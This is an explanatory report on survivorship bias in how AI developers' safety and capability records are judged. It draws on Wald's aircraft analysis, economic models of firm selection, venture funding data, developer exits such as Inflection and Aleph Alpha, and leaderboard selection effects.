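# Survivorship Bias in the Safety and Capability Records of AI Developers

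## What survivorship bias means for AI developers

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that survive long enough to be observed. Investment funds are the textbook case. An investor who averages the past returns of today's funds gets a figure that is too high, because it leaves out the funds that closed, many of them after poor results. The same error can occur with AI developers. Outsiders learn how these companies test their models and handle accidents mostly from the ones that kept their funding and customers long enough to be studied. Statisticians and economists have worked on survivorship bias for decades, but very little of that work concerns AI developers, so the tools have to come from research on other subjects.

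In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and its expert panel grade nine AI companies on their safety practices, using a scale from 0 to 4.3. The nine published scores average 1.27, roughly a D. That average needs no correction as a description of the nine companies, but its accuracy as an estimate for every organisation that set out to build its own AI models depends on how many are missing from the index and how they would have scored.

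### Wald's aircraft

The best-known problem of this kind comes from the Second World War. The Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which worked for the American military, studied how vulnerable aircraft were to enemy fire, but it had damage data only for planes that had come back. The mathematician Abraham Wald wrote eight memoranda on what the group could learn from those planes about the ones that had not returned.

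In the popular version, officers see bullet holes clustered on the fuselages of returning planes and propose to armour the fuselage, but Wald tells them to armour the engines because planes hit there did not return. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the mathematician Bill Casselman at first found almost no evidence for this story beyond the memoranda themselves and two short passages in a colleague's memoir, neither of which names Wald. He later added a postscript because the same colleague, W. Allen Wallis, had written elsewhere that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald started from the assumption that hits in combat fell evenly over the plane. Wallis's account supports the reasoning in the story, but no witness describes the exchange with the officers. Casselman also holds that Wald gave the military no advice, which is a little too strong, since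 the last memorandum ends with the remark that its estimates can guide the placing of armour.

The actual work is more technical than the legend and more useful. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, works through an invented raid of 400 planes. Of these, 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. He assumes that only enemy hits bring planes down, and that every hit is equally dangerous whatever the plane has already taken. Call the chance of surviving one hit q. Wald then imagines the enemy firing dummy bullets, so that each plane collects its full number of hits. Of the planes due to collect two hits, a share q × q would survive real ones; of those due three, q × q × q. Dividing the number that came back with a given number of hits by the matching share therefore recovers the number that set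 out to collect them. The recovered numbers have to add up to 160, which is the 400 planes less the 240 that nobody hit:

68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

Without inspecting any wrecks, Wald calculated that q = 0.85, which means a hit brings a plane down about 15 percent of the time.

He then asked which parts of the plane were weak. In his example, the engines make up 27 percent of the exposed area but account for 19 percent of the hits on returning planes. The fuselage makes up 35 percent of the area and accounts for 39 percent of the hits. If bullets land on each part in proportion to its area, some planes hit in the engines must have been lost. To find the chance that a plane survives a hit on a given part, he divides that part's share of the observed hits by its share of the area, then multiplies by 0.85. The result is 0.61 for the engines and 0.95 for the fuselage, so an engine hit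 destroys the plane 39 percent of the time and a fuselage hit 5 percent.

This step requires information that the returning planes cannot provide, as Wald pointed out. Suppose a plane has two areas and all the holes on the returning planes are in one of them. The enemy may never hit the other area, or every hit there may be fatal. The returning planes would look the same either way. Wald's solution was to bring in outside knowledge, either from the spread of the enemy's guns or from test firing with dummy bullets.

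When Wald wanted to assume less, he calculated the lowest and highest values that fit the known data instead of a single answer. In one example, he assumed that each hit lowers a plane's chance of surviving the next one by between 10 and 20 percent. The chance of surviving the first hit then lies between 0.84 and 0.97. Analysts later applied the method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars, according to the publisher's note to Wald (1980).

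Wald knew how many planes had set out, and he could assume that enemy fire explained the losses, though Casselman points out that mechanical failure also killed many airmen. People who study AI developers seldom have either advantage. A company can disappear for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work, and often no one had counted it to begin with.

### Developers, exits and records

In this report, a developer is an organisation that trains its own AI models or builds its own AI driving system. A developer exits when it stops doing this, whether through closure, bankruptcy, sale, the loss of its core staff or a change of business. A company that drops its own models and sells services built on someone else's has therefore exited, even if it is profitable and keeps its name. A survivor is a developer still working on its own models or systems at the time of the evaluation. The right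 comparison group is the entry cohort, which is all the developers active at a chosen start date, including those that later exit.

A developer's record is the test results, incidents, disclosures and ratings that outsiders can observe. Its underlying risk is the probability that its practices lead to serious harm, whether or not harm has yet occurred. The two can differ widely. A careless developer may have a clean record because it has been lucky or has few users, while a careful one may have a long list of incidents because it looks for them and publishes what it finds. The Future of Life Institute concedes a version of this problem when it says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights (the files that contain a trained model), because companies rarely disclose it. It also has to take official company reports as truthful.

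Survivorship bias in any numerical measure is the measure's average among surviving developers minus its average among all developers that started. Most published measures describe developers' records, so correcting their averages for missing companies does not produce a measure of underlying risk.

### Three filters

Between the entry cohort and a published average stand three sets of decisions, and people often run them together under the one name.

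A developer that cannot attract enough investment or customers leaves the market, whatever the state of its safety work. This selection produces survivorship bias in the strict sense, and whether it favours careful or careless developers is an empirical question.

The Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies it rated mainly from those that have the most capable models available, or once had them and still invest in new ones. It also made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. These rules are sensible for an index of leading companies, but a developer that gives up on new frontier models no longer qualifies under them, so the selection partly depends on which developers have survived in the market. The link is loose. The institute kept DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for one more edition because of its sustained investment, although it was outside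 the top ten at the time of selection. Many active developers are also left out for reasons unrelated to survival.

Companies decide what to disclose. Five of the nine answered the institute's survey. The other four still received grades based on public material, but a reader cannot easily tell from those grades whether a company does little or does more without disclosing it. The institute lists this among its own limitations. Undisclosed information distorts the record of a company that is included, which is a different problem from a company being missing altogether. Better disclosure rules would help with the first problem, but they would not add a developer that closed three years ago to the record.

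### The size and direction of the bias

The arithmetic of the bias is short. Let e be the share of the entry cohort that exited, S the average score of the survivors and X the average score of the developers that exited, each taken from the same test at the same date. The average for everyone, A, weights the two groups by their size:

A = (1 − e) × S + e × X

Subtract both sides from S and collect the terms:

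S − A = e × (S − X)

In words, the survivors' average minus the average for all developers equals the share of developers that exited times the difference between the survivors' average and the exiters' average. This is an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers and doesn't depend on why developers fail.

Suppose four of ten developers exit. The six survivors average 60 points out of 100, and the four that exited averaged 40. The average for all ten is (6 × 60 + 4 × 40) / 10 = 52, so an average of only the survivors is 8 points too high. This error is the share of developers that exited (0.4) multiplied by the gap between the two groups' averages (20 points).

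The sign of the bias depends entirely on the exiters. Leave the survivors at 60 and suppose the four exiters had averaged 70, perhaps because they spent on testing what their rivals spent on sales. The full average is then 64, and the survivors make the field look 4 points worse than it was. If the exiters had averaged 60, the bias would be zero even though four developers in ten had gone. High turnover is therefore no evidence of bias on its own, and a claim that survivors flatter the field is always a claim that the exiters had worse records. (The signs turn round for measures on which a high number is bad. If the score counts incidents, survivors look too good when the bias is negative.)

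When exit is unrelated to the record, the bias is therefore zero on average, though any single group of ten will show some gap by luck. Suppose that in the example every survivor scored exactly 60 and every exiter exactly 40, so the average for all ten was 52. If four of the ten had instead dropped out by lottery, the survivors' average would typically have landed within about 3 points of 52. The full 8-point bias would appear only if the lottery removed the four weakest, a 1 in 210 chance. With so few AI developers, a modest gap between survivors and exiters can easily be chance.

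The same identity applies to the other filters if "exited" is replaced with "left out", and the Future of Life Institute's scores provide real numbers. The five companies that answered the institute's survey have an average score of 1.83, and the four that did not answer have an average of 0.58. Averaging only the respondents would overstate the nine-company figure by 4/9 × 1.25, or about 0.56 points, which is the difference between a D and a C−. Part of that gap is built in, because the institute counts answering the survey as one of its 37 indicators and uses the answers as evidence for others. Most people would guess the direction of the gap, but an outsider can check it only because the institute also graded the companies that did not answer. Nobody has done the equivalent for the developers that exited, and although e can be found by patient counting, X is usually missing.

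### Selection and adaptation

The identity compares developers at one date and holds each developer's score fixed, but scores also change over time. Selection changes the average score of the companies an observer can see by changing which companies remain, while adaptation changes it by changing the scores of those that remain. An observer cannot distinguish the two effects from the average alone.

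In the example, the visible average rises from 52 to 60 when the four weakest developers exit, although no developer has changed anything. Statisticians call this a composition effect, a change in a group's average caused by members joining or leaving. The average would also have risen from 52 to 60 if all ten had stayed and each had improved by 8 points. The two cases are very different for the public, because in the second all ten developers are still working and have become more careful.

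The two effects can also have opposite signs. If the four weakest developers exit and each of the six survivors then slips by 3 points, the visible average is 57, up 5 from where it began, even though every remaining developer has become worse. Selection contributed +8 and adaptation −3. A commentator who saw only the two averages would probably write that the industry was improving.

Outside pressure can work through selection or adaptation. The Future of Life Institute hopes for adaptation, and publishes its grades to create reputational pressure that counters competition, which may reward profits over safety. Its 2026 findings also include unwelcome adaptation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits, and some of them pointed to what competitors might do. All four are survivors,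 so selection cannot explain the change, but competition may have pushed them to make it. A finding that exit was unrelated to safety would therefore not show that market pressure had no effect on safety. To separate selection from adaptation, an observer has to follow the same developers over time and keep the last known score of each one that drops out.

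## How funding and markets decide which developers remain

Investors, customers and suppliers of computing power largely decide which developers exit, and so how far the survivors' safety scores misrepresent the whole field. They judge a developer by what they can see, mainly its founders, test scores and growth. They seldom see how it responds internally to a worrying test result.

An independent start-up that wants to train its own models needs seed money, computing power, a model good enough to compete, further investment and eventually revenue. It can fail at any of these stages. Inflection AI, an American start-up, got through most of them in two years before Microsoft hired nearly all its staff in March 2024. The UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, investigated the hiring and published its reasoning in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees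 of Inflection* (2024), so outsiders know more than usual about how this developer came to an end.

### From seed money to revenue

Seed investors pay for a prototype and an early test of demand. The company has no model yet, so they can judge little besides the founders and the plan. Inflection's founders were Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Anyone could look up their past work, but the company's safety practice could not be inspected because it had not yet built anything that needed testing. Seed money is also unevenly spread. Start-ups of all kinds raised $12 billion in seed funding in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the research company Crunchbase in SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). Rounds of $100 million or more took $2.8 billion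 of it, and rounds of $10 million or less took $5 billion.

Training a competitive model takes far more computing power than an ordinary seed round can buy. Inflection trained its second model on 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and planned to use a cluster of 22,000 for later ones, according to Maginative's *Inflection Unveils Inflection-2, Claims New AI Model Outperforms Rivals*. A developer without its own data centres has to get that capacity from another company, which may also be an investor and a rival. Microsoft took part in Inflection's funding rounds and gave it a line of credit while running a competing chatbot. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA also found that new contract terms had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for computing power, though Microsoft kept a right of first refusal over new capacity. A supplier has to know how many chips a developer wants and whether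 it can pay, but can close the deal without asking how the developer tests for dangerous behaviour.

Once a model exists, everyone can see its scores on standard tests. On 7 March 2024 Inflection released Inflection-2.5 and claimed that it came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 while using 40 percent as much computation for training. In *Inflection-2.5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) counted it among four models that had reached GPT-4's class within about a month, if the claim held. Twelve days after the release, Microsoft announced that it had hired Inflection's team.

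Good scores did not keep Inflection going. The CMA accepted that its chatbot, Pi, had roughly the same general ability as many of its competitors. Inflection had tried to set Pi apart by its emotional intelligence, but the CMA understood that there were no objective criteria for measuring this in a model, and competitors did not see it as much of a threat. A developer with unusually careful safety practices may face the same difficulty, because a quality that outsiders cannot measure is hard to sell.

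Later investors can look at usage and revenue, and they have become more demanding. The investment firm DataTribe estimates that a strong candidate for a Series A round, the first large one after seed funding, now has about $3 million in annual recurring revenue. The old rule of thumb was about $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026). The number of Series A deals in the United States has barely changed since early 2025 while the number of seed-funded companies has grown, so more companies are competing for each deal. These figures cover start-ups in every sector. Developers of the most advanced models raise much larger sums. Sixteen companies raised $1 billion or more in the second quarter of 2026, and Crunchbase classed seven of them as frontier AI laboratories, including the Chinese developers DeepSeek,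 StepFun and Moonshot AI.

A developer eventually needs customers who pay. Millions of people used Inflection's Pi each week, as Fortune (2024) reported at the time of the Microsoft deal, but Pi was free and Inflection could not keep its user numbers growing. The company had also begun to offer its models to businesses, but none of the potential customers who engaged with the offer named a feature that made it more attractive than established suppliers' products. A developer can postpone the need for revenue by selling shares to the public, as the Chinese developer Zhipu did when it raised about $558 million in Hong Kong, according to S&P Global (2026), but public investors also want to see growth.

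### Jovanovic's model of selection

*Selection and the Evolution of Industry* (Jovanovic, 1982) gives a standard economic account of how a process like this sorts firms. It aims to explain why small firms grow faster than large ones and fail more often. In this theory, firms start without knowing how efficient they are and find out by operating. The efficient ones grow and survive, while the inefficient ones shrink and leave.

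Hopenhayn (1992) summarises the assumptions. Each firm has its own average productivity, which it doesn't know. Its result in each period is that average plus a random disturbance, independent of those in other periods. The firm knows how large the disturbances tend to be, so it can work out how much to trust its results. It leaves when it expects to do better elsewhere.

If both productivity and luck follow a bell curve, the firm's best estimate of itself after n years is a weighted average:

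estimate = (1 − w) × average of all entrants + w × its own average result, where w = n / (n + k)

Here k is the variance of yearly luck divided by the variance of true productivity among entrants. In an invented industry where true productivity averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and yearly luck has a standard deviation of 20, k = 400/100 = 4. A firm gives its own results a weight of one fifth after one year, one half after four and four fifths after sixteen. If its results average 30, it should estimate its productivity at 46 after one year, 40 after four and 34 after sixteen.

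Selection is therefore slow and makes mistakes. Suppose 100 firms enter this industry, half with a true productivity of 60 and half with 40, and each leaves if its estimate falls below 46 after one year. That happens when the first result is below 30. On average about 15 of the 50 weak firms and 3 of the 50 strong ones will leave. Of the 82 that remain, 35 are weak, so a year of selection has cut the weak firms' share from 50 percent to 43 percent at the cost of three good firms. (In the full model the cut-off changes with age, because a young firm that holds on may still discover that it is better than it looks.)

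The model implies that young survivors are better on average than the entry cohort, but that many are weak firms that have not yet had enough bad results to give up. Firms that have survived many years of trading are more reliably efficient. Inflection developed its own AI models for only two years, and many of its rivals are also young, so on this theory more of the companies that outsiders now study are likely to exit.

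In Jovanovic's model, productivity means how cheaply and well a firm makes what it sells, and the theory has no term for harm to others. Even if the market sorted AI developers exactly as he describes, the bias in their safety scores would depend on whether the efficient developers were also the careful ones.

### Developers that survive on other people's money

AI developers differ from the firms in Jovanovic's model in several ways. First, Jovanovic's firms learn about a fixed quantity, whereas a developer's products and know-how can quickly go out of date, as the CMA notes. A developer with an excellent AI model may have to raise money for a far more expensive successor within a year or two, and investors will be able to learn less and less about the new attempt from the old results.

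A larger difference is that Google, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba can finance their AI models from other businesses. A model that would bankrupt a start-up may survive for years at such a company if management considers it strategically important. Venture capital figures leave out this spending, which may be large. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* cites an experimental estimate that companies and public bodies in the European Union invested as much as €294 billion in AI-related assets in 2023. That is about 2.4 times the venture capital that AI firms raised worldwide in the same year.

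A rich parent company does not guarantee a developer's survival, because its managers can drop a project that an independent company would have fought to keep. *The AI graveyard*, Forristal's running list of AI failures for TechCrunch, cites S&P figures showing that about 42 percent of corporate AI initiatives are abandoned. Most of those initiatives presumably use AI rather than train new models, so the percentage is only a rough guide to how parent companies treat their developers.

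Governments support developers too. Fortune (2026) reported that countries including South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates want "sovereign" AI systems as an alternative to American and Chinese ones, and give priority to local companies. The OECD suggests that policymakers can help companies of strategic national interest when they face barriers. This support makes survival depend partly on where a developer is based. France or South Korea may sustain a national developer that would have failed in California, where rivals are better funded and no government needs a local champion.

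The German developer Aleph Alpha lost its independence despite political backing. Many of its customers were public bodies in the European Union, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It had already stopped building large language models and parted with its founder, Jonas Andrulis, when the Canadian developer Cohere agreed to take it over in April 2026, as The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports. The German and Canadian governments both supported the deal. The money came from the Schwarz Group, a German retail company that already held a large stake in Aleph Alpha and committed €500 million, according to Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026). "Takeover" is a more accurate description than the announcement's account of two companies joining forces, because Cohere's shareholders were to own about 90 percent of the combined company. The newsletter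 hightechinvesting's *Aleph Alpha & Cohere* gives that figure, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt.

Because parents and states can rescue commercially weak developers, the survivors probably differ less from the exiters in efficiency than Jovanovic's model would suggest.

### Exits and near-exits since 2024

Exits are harder to count than new companies. Most entries on Forristal's list, which runs to autumn 2026, are products and apps, such as Humane's wearable AI Pin, rather than organisations that trained their own models. Leadership changes can also look like exits. A founder's departure may be a sign of trouble, but a developer that keeps training models afterwards has survived. Emad Mostaque, for example, was no longer chief executive of Stability AI, which he had founded, when Kopytoff (2024) discussed the company alongside Inflection in *Do shake-ups at 2 high-profile AI companies signal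 more to come?*

The four cases below are examples and not a sample, so nobody could calculate an exit rate from them.

| Developer | Date | Route | Reported cause | Staff and models | Exit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | Licence-and-hire deal with Microsoft | User numbers stopped growing (CMA) | Nearly all staff joined Microsoft, which took a licence; Inflection kept its models | Yes, though its new management disagrees |
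| Stability AI | By late March 2024 | Founder no longer chief executive (Kopytoff) | – | – | No, a near-exit at most |
| Character.AI | 2024 and October 2026 | Licence-and-hire deal with Google, then bankruptcy | Legal, regulatory and operational trouble (Forristal) | Founders went to Google; the app kept running during the bankruptcy sale | Yes |
| Aleph Alpha | April 2026 (announced) | Takeover by Cohere | Had already left the large-model race (The Decoder) | About 250 staff and its specialised models to join Cohere | Partly before the deal, fully once it closes |

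A developer's exit date can depend on which kinds of developer a study covers. Aleph Alpha stopped competing on large models some time before Cohere's takeover but still had specialised language models for European companies and public institutions, according to TechCrunch's *Why Cohere is merging with Aleph Alpha*. A study of large-model developers would therefore record an earlier exit than a study of all language-model developers. Either scope is defensible if the researcher chooses it before looking at the scores.

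### Licence-and-hire deals

In a licence-and-hire deal, a larger company licenses a developer's technology and hires its core staff without buying the company. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff and put Suleyman in charge of a new division, Microsoft AI. It bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and paid the company and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring. It also increased Inflection's line of credit and agreed that some of the engineers it hired would support Inflection for a transition period. The CMA removed the sums from its published decision, but *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported a headline figure of $650 million.

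Sean White, who became Inflection's chief executive on the day of the announcement, told Tech Brew (2025) that "there was no acquisition." He said Microsoft licensed the code and made a copy, some people left, and Inflection carried on as an independent company.

The CMA gave more weight to what had moved to Microsoft than to who owned Inflection. Under British merger law, an enterprise is a set of business activities, and a group of employees with their know-how can qualify as one. Because models and chatbots become outdated quickly without further work, the CMA regarded the development team as the core of Inflection's business. That team was now following its old plans at Microsoft, and the CMA concluded that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. It let the deal stand because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to reduce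 competition substantially.

White is describing the company called Inflection, which survived, while the CMA is describing the organisation that had trained Inflection-2.5, which did not. The CMA's approach is more useful for studying developers' safety practice, because practice depends on the people who train and test the models. By that standard, Inflection exited in March 2024.

Inflection's later history complicates the case. The company turned to business customers, and in August 2024 it limited free use of Pi, according to Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024). By the March 2025 Tech Brew interview, it had a new family of models but had given up competing for the largest clusters of chips. In August 2026 it returned to consumers with a companion product, as Renascence's *Inflection AI relaunches with Pi Journeys after Microsoft exit* (2026) reported.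 If Inflection trains its own models again, it would be cleanest to record an exit in 2024 and a new entrant under the old name, because treating it as one continuous developer would combine the safety records of two different teams.

Whether a study counts a licence-and-hire deal as an exit can change the bias it measures. Suppose three of ten developers have closed and a fourth has made such a deal. The exit share is 30 percent if the fourth counts as a survivor and 40 percent if it doesn't. If the survivors outscore the exiters by 20 points in both cases, the bias is 6 points under the first count and 8 under the second, though moving a developer between the groups would normally change the gap as well. A careful study would report both results.

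These deals also fit Jovanovic's theory badly. In his theory, firms leave because their results are poor, and Inflection's commercial results were poor. But Microsoft paid for the team, which suggests that it thought highly of the people whose product was struggling. The OECD similarly notes that an acquisition can reflect a large company's strategy rather than the quality or success of the smaller company's technology. Such an exit is therefore weak evidence that the developer was bad at its work, and by itself no evidence that it was careless.

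### How concentrated the funding is

Research companies define AI start-ups and venture deals differently, so their totals cannot be combined. Using data from the research company Preqin, the OECD reported that AI firms worldwide raised $258.7 billion in venture capital in 2025, or 61 percent of all venture capital. Deals of more than $100 million accounted for about 73 percent of the AI money, and the five largest brought in nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of it. The average AI deal was worth $35.8 million, but the median was $5 million.

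Crunchbase's total for funding of AI start-ups in 2025 was lower, at $203 billion. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, received 40 percent of it, according to Venture Capital Journal's *Funding for AI dominated in VC in 2025*.

Start-up funding became much more concentrated in early 2026. In February, OpenAI, Anthropic and the driverless-car company Waymo received 83 percent of the $189 billion that start-ups in all industries raised worldwide, according to Crunchbase data (Lazarus, 2026, *February was the biggest month in venture history*). Over the first half of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone raised $217 billion, or 43 percent of the $510 billion raised worldwide.

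Their share then fell. From January to September, OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, about a third of the $698.3 billion that another research company, CB Insights, recorded for all start-ups, according to Коммерсантъ's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). Most of the third quarter's money went to other companies, including $5 billion to the AI developer Safe Superintelligence, but the two companies' nine-month total of $227 billion was still 46 percent of the $495.5 billion that CB Insights counted for AI.

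The number of venture deals fell by 18 percent over the same nine months compared with a year earlier. Part of that drop may disappear as the data improve, because research companies often learn about small deals late. Silicon Canals cites a Crunchbase warning about this delay in early-stage funding data, and the OECD notes the same problem in Preqin's data. The delay creates a selection effect, because the newest figures are most complete for well-known companies.

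Concentrated funding means that the survival of the largest developers depends on a small number of very large investment decisions, and that exits may come in groups. In Jovanovic's model, each firm has its own bad luck, but developers that depend on the same investors, or on the same general enthusiasm for AI, can all have bad luck in the same year. Concentrated funding does not prove that other developers are exiting, because a developer can train small models on a modest budget for years.

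According to the OECD, venture capital for AI fell from $257.3 billion in 2021 to $123.6 billion in 2023 and did not return to its earlier level until 2025. A slump like that can force developers to close regardless of the quality of their models or safety work. The exit share may be much higher for a cohort that starts just before a slump than for one that starts just after it. Studies of different periods could therefore find different biases even if investors judged developers in the same way.

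### Do investors reward safety?

The funding figures do not cover safety practice, so they cannot show whether investors reward or penalise it. Research on disclosure offers somewhat closer evidence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers from 0 to 100 on how much they reveal about matters such as training data, computing power, testing and use, and the average was about 41. For many of the topics where companies reveal least, the researchers do not expect market forces to improve disclosure.

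Customers may make some difference. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78, and all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand documentation that consumers don't ask for. The scores could also reflect effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for the index did considerably better. Wan and colleagues think the differences have more to do with each company's priorities than with outside pressure.

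Investors still fund some secretive developers. xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest score on the index, 14, and the French developer Mistral was also in the low group. Yet xAI was one of four companies that together raised $188 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Mistral raised $3.5 billion in the third. OpenAI and Anthropic, which raised the most, were in the middle group. This does not show that investors prefer secrecy, because the companies also differ in size, technical ability and reputation, any of which could explain the funding.

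Inflection's history does not settle the matter either. The company had signed the voluntary AI commitments that the White House negotiated with developers, and Suleyman said publicly that it took safety seriously. Investors and customers could see the pledge, and the company still failed to find a lasting market. But the CMA's explanation for that failure concerns users and rival products and gives no reason to think that the pledge helped or hurt.

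A proper test would compare developers with similar models and growth, and check whether those that invest more in safety get better or worse terms in their next funding round. But investors cannot easily observe how much a developer invests in safety either, though they can observe safety failures. Character.AI, for example, named legal and regulatory trouble among the reasons for its bankruptcy. If investors respond to lawsuits and scandals but not to the practices that make them more or less likely, they will stop funding careless developers only after something has gone wrong, and will keep funding equally careless ones that have been lucky.

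## Why survivors' capability results can overstate their ability

Investors and customers judge developers partly by test scores, so the developers that keep their funding tend to have scored well. Some of them scored well because they are good at building models, and some because they were lucky. Luck here means anything in a result that could come out differently on another try, such as which questions the testers picked or how one training run turned out. In the simplest model, the two parts add up:

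observed score = ability + luck

Good and bad luck roughly cancel out across all the companies that entered the field in the same period, but not among the high scorers, because good luck helped some of them score high. Any group of companies that remains in the record because of its scores will therefore look more able than it is, even if every test was fair and every company reported honestly.

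### The best of ten

Suppose ten developers have exactly the same ability and their scores differ only by luck, which follows a bell curve. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If scores average 500 points with a standard deviation of 20, the leader will typically get about 531, but its expected score on the next test is still 500. The leader's margin above the mean grows slowly with the number of competitors, from 0.56 standard deviations for the best of two to 1.87 for the best of 20 and 2.25 for the best of 50.

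Real developers differ in ability. If ability and luck both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a developer's ability is the weighted average that Jovanovic's firms use. The weight on a single score equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from ability, so if ability accounts for half the variance, half the leader's advantage should last. For example, when ability and luck each have a standard deviation of 20 points, the leader of ten developers will score about 544 on average, and about 522 on the next test. Statisticians call this drop regression to the mean, and it happens even though the developer has not become any worse.

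Groups of survivors also regress toward the mean. In the invented cohort of ten developers, the six survivors averaged 60 points and the full ten averaged 52. If exit depended only on that score, and half the variance in scores was luck, the survivors would average about 56 on a fresh test. The four that exited would average about 46, up from 40. The survivorship bias would fall from 8 points on the original test to about 4 on the new one.

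More tests make the estimate of a developer's ability more accurate, as more years of operation do for Jovanovic's firms. With four equally noisy, independent tests instead of one, the weight on the developer's own results rises from one half to four fifths.

### Why survivors look consistent

Survivorship bias can also distort a check on whether the same developers do well repeatedly. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992) showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* that leaving out failed mutual funds can make performance look predictable when it is not. In their numerical examples, the effect was strong enough to account for the evidence of predictability that researchers were then reporting.

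Survivors can look more capable than they are because developers take different amounts of risk. Imagine 100 cautious developers that score 50 every year, and 100 risk-takers that try untested methods and are equally likely to score 70 or 30 each year. Both groups average 50. Any developer that scores below 40 runs out of money. After two years, all the cautious developers remain, along with about 25 risk-takers, all of which scored 70 twice. A researcher who looks only at the survivors will see that every developer with a high score in the first year had one again in the second, which looks like skill. In the third year, those 25 risk-takers will average about 50, and about half of them will fail.

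Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, reran the simulation by Brown and his colleagues. They created 600 funds with different levels of risk and dropped the worst 10 percent each year for four years, which left 393. Among the survivors, the half that did better in one year also did better in the next, although all the funds had equal skill.

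With eight groups, however, the worst survivors of one year tended to recover and overtake the groups just above them, giving the later results a J shape. Cautious funds rarely do very badly, so the bottom group consists mostly of risk-takers, and those that survived the next year must have done fairly well in it. Lasting differences in skill would instead produce a steady rise from the worst group to the best. Hendricks and his colleagues had found roughly that rise in real mutual funds, which suggests their short-run consistency was genuine.

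The direction of the error also depends on how quickly failure leads to exit. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) explain in *Mutual Fund Survivorship* that survivors look misleadingly consistent when one bad year is enough to close a fund. If funds close only after several years of poor results, the sample mainly loses those that did badly throughout. Funds with one bad year and one good one remain, so the survivors look less consistent than the full group.

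In a study of 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995, the top tenth of funds by one year's return beat the bottom tenth by 0.63 percentage points a month over the following year. Among only the funds still operating at the end of 1995, the difference was 0.52 points.

AI developers probably include both kinds, since one bad model can close a start-up but not Google. Leaving out developers that exited could therefore make successful start-ups look more consistent than they are and wealthy developers look more erratic than they are. To correct either error, an analyst would need to know why each developer exited.

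### When extreme success is a weak sign of ability

In the simple model of ability plus luck, a higher score always implies higher expected ability, even though part of the advantage will fade. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, describe conditions in which this is no longer true. They study settings where success makes further success more likely, so that an early accident can grow into a large difference. *A normative theory of luck* summarises their argument that exceptional success tends to occur where this reinforcement is strong, and that early luck can overwhelm merit there.

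A chatbot with a better commercial result can have a lower expected ability, as an invented example shows. Suppose each chatbot's result is its ability plus luck, and ability averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Four fifths of chatbots compete in calm markets, where luck has a standard deviation of 5. The rest compete in volatile markets, where early users attract more users and luck has a standard deviation of 30. A chatbot with a result of 70 probably comes from a calm market, and the best estimate of its ability is about 62. A result of 110 is practically impossible in a calm market, so a chatbot with that result almost certainly comes from a volatile one. Results there depend mostly on luck, so the best estimate of its ability is only about 56.

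This argument applies better to user numbers and revenue than to test scores, because popularity does not make a model solve more mathematics problems. It still applies indirectly to test scores, since revenue helps determine which developers can afford to build another model.

The evidence that top performers are the least reliable is mixed. According to the editorial *Decision making and problem solving in organizations*, Liu and Tsay compared academics' citation counts with a survey of their work's merit. Citations and merit diverged most for publications with moderately high success. Papers at the very top seemed to need both early recognition and high quality. If AI markets work the same way, observers should be more suspicious of fairly successful developers than of the few at the top.

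Continued selection can also lower the average skill of survivors after first raising it, as Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show in *When More Selection is Worse*. This can happen when luck lasts and a few firms have an enormous amount of it. Mild selection mostly removes unskilled firms, but very harsh selection may leave only the firms with enormous luck, whose skill is ordinary. A wealthy parent company may be this kind of luck for an AI developer.

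### Selection inside a company

A developer can also select for luck when choosing among its own models. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. If a developer enters several private variants of a model and releases only the one with the highest score, it selects in the same way as in the best-of-ten example.

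*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the leaderboard for vision models, for a total of 43. Google had 10 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and enters its own models.

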